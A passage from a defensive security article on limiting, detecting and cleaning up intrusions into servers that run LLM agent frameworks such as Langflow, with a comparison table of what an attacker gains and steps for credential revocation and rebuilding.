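- Its container can use the Docker socket, and two other containers on the host hold four passwords between them.
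- It can connect to 60 internal machines and anywhere on the internet.

In the second version, the server holds only the chatbot's flow. Its three secrets are a virtual key with a $20 daily limit, a password for a database account that can only read the table of delivery dates, and Langflow's encryption key. The server has no cloud role or Docker socket, and can connect only to the LLM gateway and the database server.

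| What the intruder gets | Convenient server | Restricted server |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials to read | 44 | 3 |
| Flows to read and change | 30 | 1 |
| Company databases to read | 5 | 1 table |
| Company databases to change | 5 | 0 |
| Storage buckets to read and change | 18 | 0 |
| Other containers to control | 2 | 0 |
| Internal machines to reach | 60 | 2 |
| Internet addresses to reach | Any | None |
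| Model use to spend | Up to the provider's limit | $20 a day |

The 44 credentials are the three in the environment, 12 in Langflow, 25 in the secrets manager and four in the other containers. The damage could be larger than the table shows, because some of those credentials probably open systems it doesn't list. An attacker can also use the provider key from their own computer, but can't use the virtual key there if only internal machines can reach the gateway.

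An intruder on the restricted server can still read every customer's delivery date, see what visitors type, and change the chatbot's answers, perhaps to send customers to a fake payment page. They can also attack the gateway and database server directly. If the gateway has an unpatched flaw like those in LiteLLM, the intruder may get the provider keys after all.

The retailer could reduce the risk further by replacing the database password with a small service that returns one delivery date when given an order number and postcode. The intruder would then have to guess both, or wait for customers to type them. But the retailer would have to write and maintain another program.

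The restricted server is also more work to change. If the chatbot needs to look up returns as well as deliveries, someone has to extend the database permissions, and possibly the network rules. On the convenient server, a developer could add the feature in a few minutes without asking anyone.

### Noticing an intruder

According to Microsoft, the most useful early sign of the LiteLLM attack was the gateway starting programs it does not normally need, such as a command-line shell or a download tool. Other signs included a process reading the gateway's environment variables, new scheduled tasks, new SSH keys, and connections to unfamiliar addresses.

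One such event may be harmless, because an administrator might have opened a command line to fix something, and Langflow itself starts other programs when it runs local MCP servers. Microsoft recommends treating a combination of signs as stronger evidence, such as a gateway that starts Python, reads its own secrets and then connects to an unknown address. Unusual behaviour is easier to recognise on a server that runs one finished flow than on one where developers try out new code every day.

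Watching for new programs will miss some attacks, because code running inside the framework's own process can read keys and send them away without starting another program. In the RAGFlow case, Microsoft could not determine from its monitoring which flaw the attackers had used, partly because the relevant code all ran in one process. But there was a warning several days before the attackers ran code, when RAGFlow fetched a web address that they supplied. An outgoing connection to a site that the application has never used is worth investigating even if nothing else seems wrong.

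Logs should go to another machine, where the framework server cannot change or delete them. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly advises keeping agents in environments without write access to logs. Detailed logs take up storage, and they need protection because they may contain customers' questions.

### Removing an intruder

Patching the faulty code prevents anyone from entering through it again, but it does not stop a program the intruder has already started, delete a scheduled job or an added SSH key, or cancel a stolen password. JADEPUFFER's scheduled job, for example, would have kept running after an upgrade.

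The search for signs of an attack should therefore cover the whole time the server was vulnerable, as Microsoft advises for Semantic Kernel. A search that starts on the day the flaw became public could miss an attacker who knew about it earlier.

If there are signs of an intruder, the operator can respond in this order.

1. **Isolate the server.** Block its network connections, but save a copy of its disk and memory before shutting it down, because some evidence exists only in memory.
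2. **Cancel every credential it could reach.** This includes secrets it could have requested from a secrets manager, even if they were never stored on the server. Someone should do this from another computer while others isolate the server, since stolen keys work elsewhere.
3. **Find out what else the intruder used.** Cloud, database and model provider logs may show where the stolen credentials worked.
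4. **Build a new server** from a clean, fully patched image, and put new credentials only on that server.

Deleting a provider's key from Langflow removes only a copy or a reference, so the operator has to cancel the key with the provider. The operator also has to revoke Langflow's own API keys. Turning off automatic login leaves old login sessions valid, but replacing Langflow's secret key should end them, because by default Langflow signs its login tokens with the same key that encrypts stored credentials. Langflow provides a script that re-encrypts those credentials with the new key.

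Cleaning the old server instead of rebuilding it is risky because an administrator cannot be sure of finding every malicious file. In the LiteLLM attack, the intruders disguised their programs and marked files as unchangeable to make them harder to remove.

Reconnecting the old database to a new server can also bring back the intruder's code, which could be hidden in a component of one of the company's flows. Operators who follow Langflow's upgrade instructions keep the same database and data directories, which makes sense if the server hasn't been compromised. After a break-in, the operator should restore a backup from before the intrusion or inspect the code in every flow before running it. Restoring a backup loses any work done since it was made.

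The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the response plan before an incident. For a framework server, a useful test is to replace all its credentials and rebuild it on an ordinary working day. If an application breaks because nobody knew it shared a key with the server, the company can fix the problem before a real intrusion.
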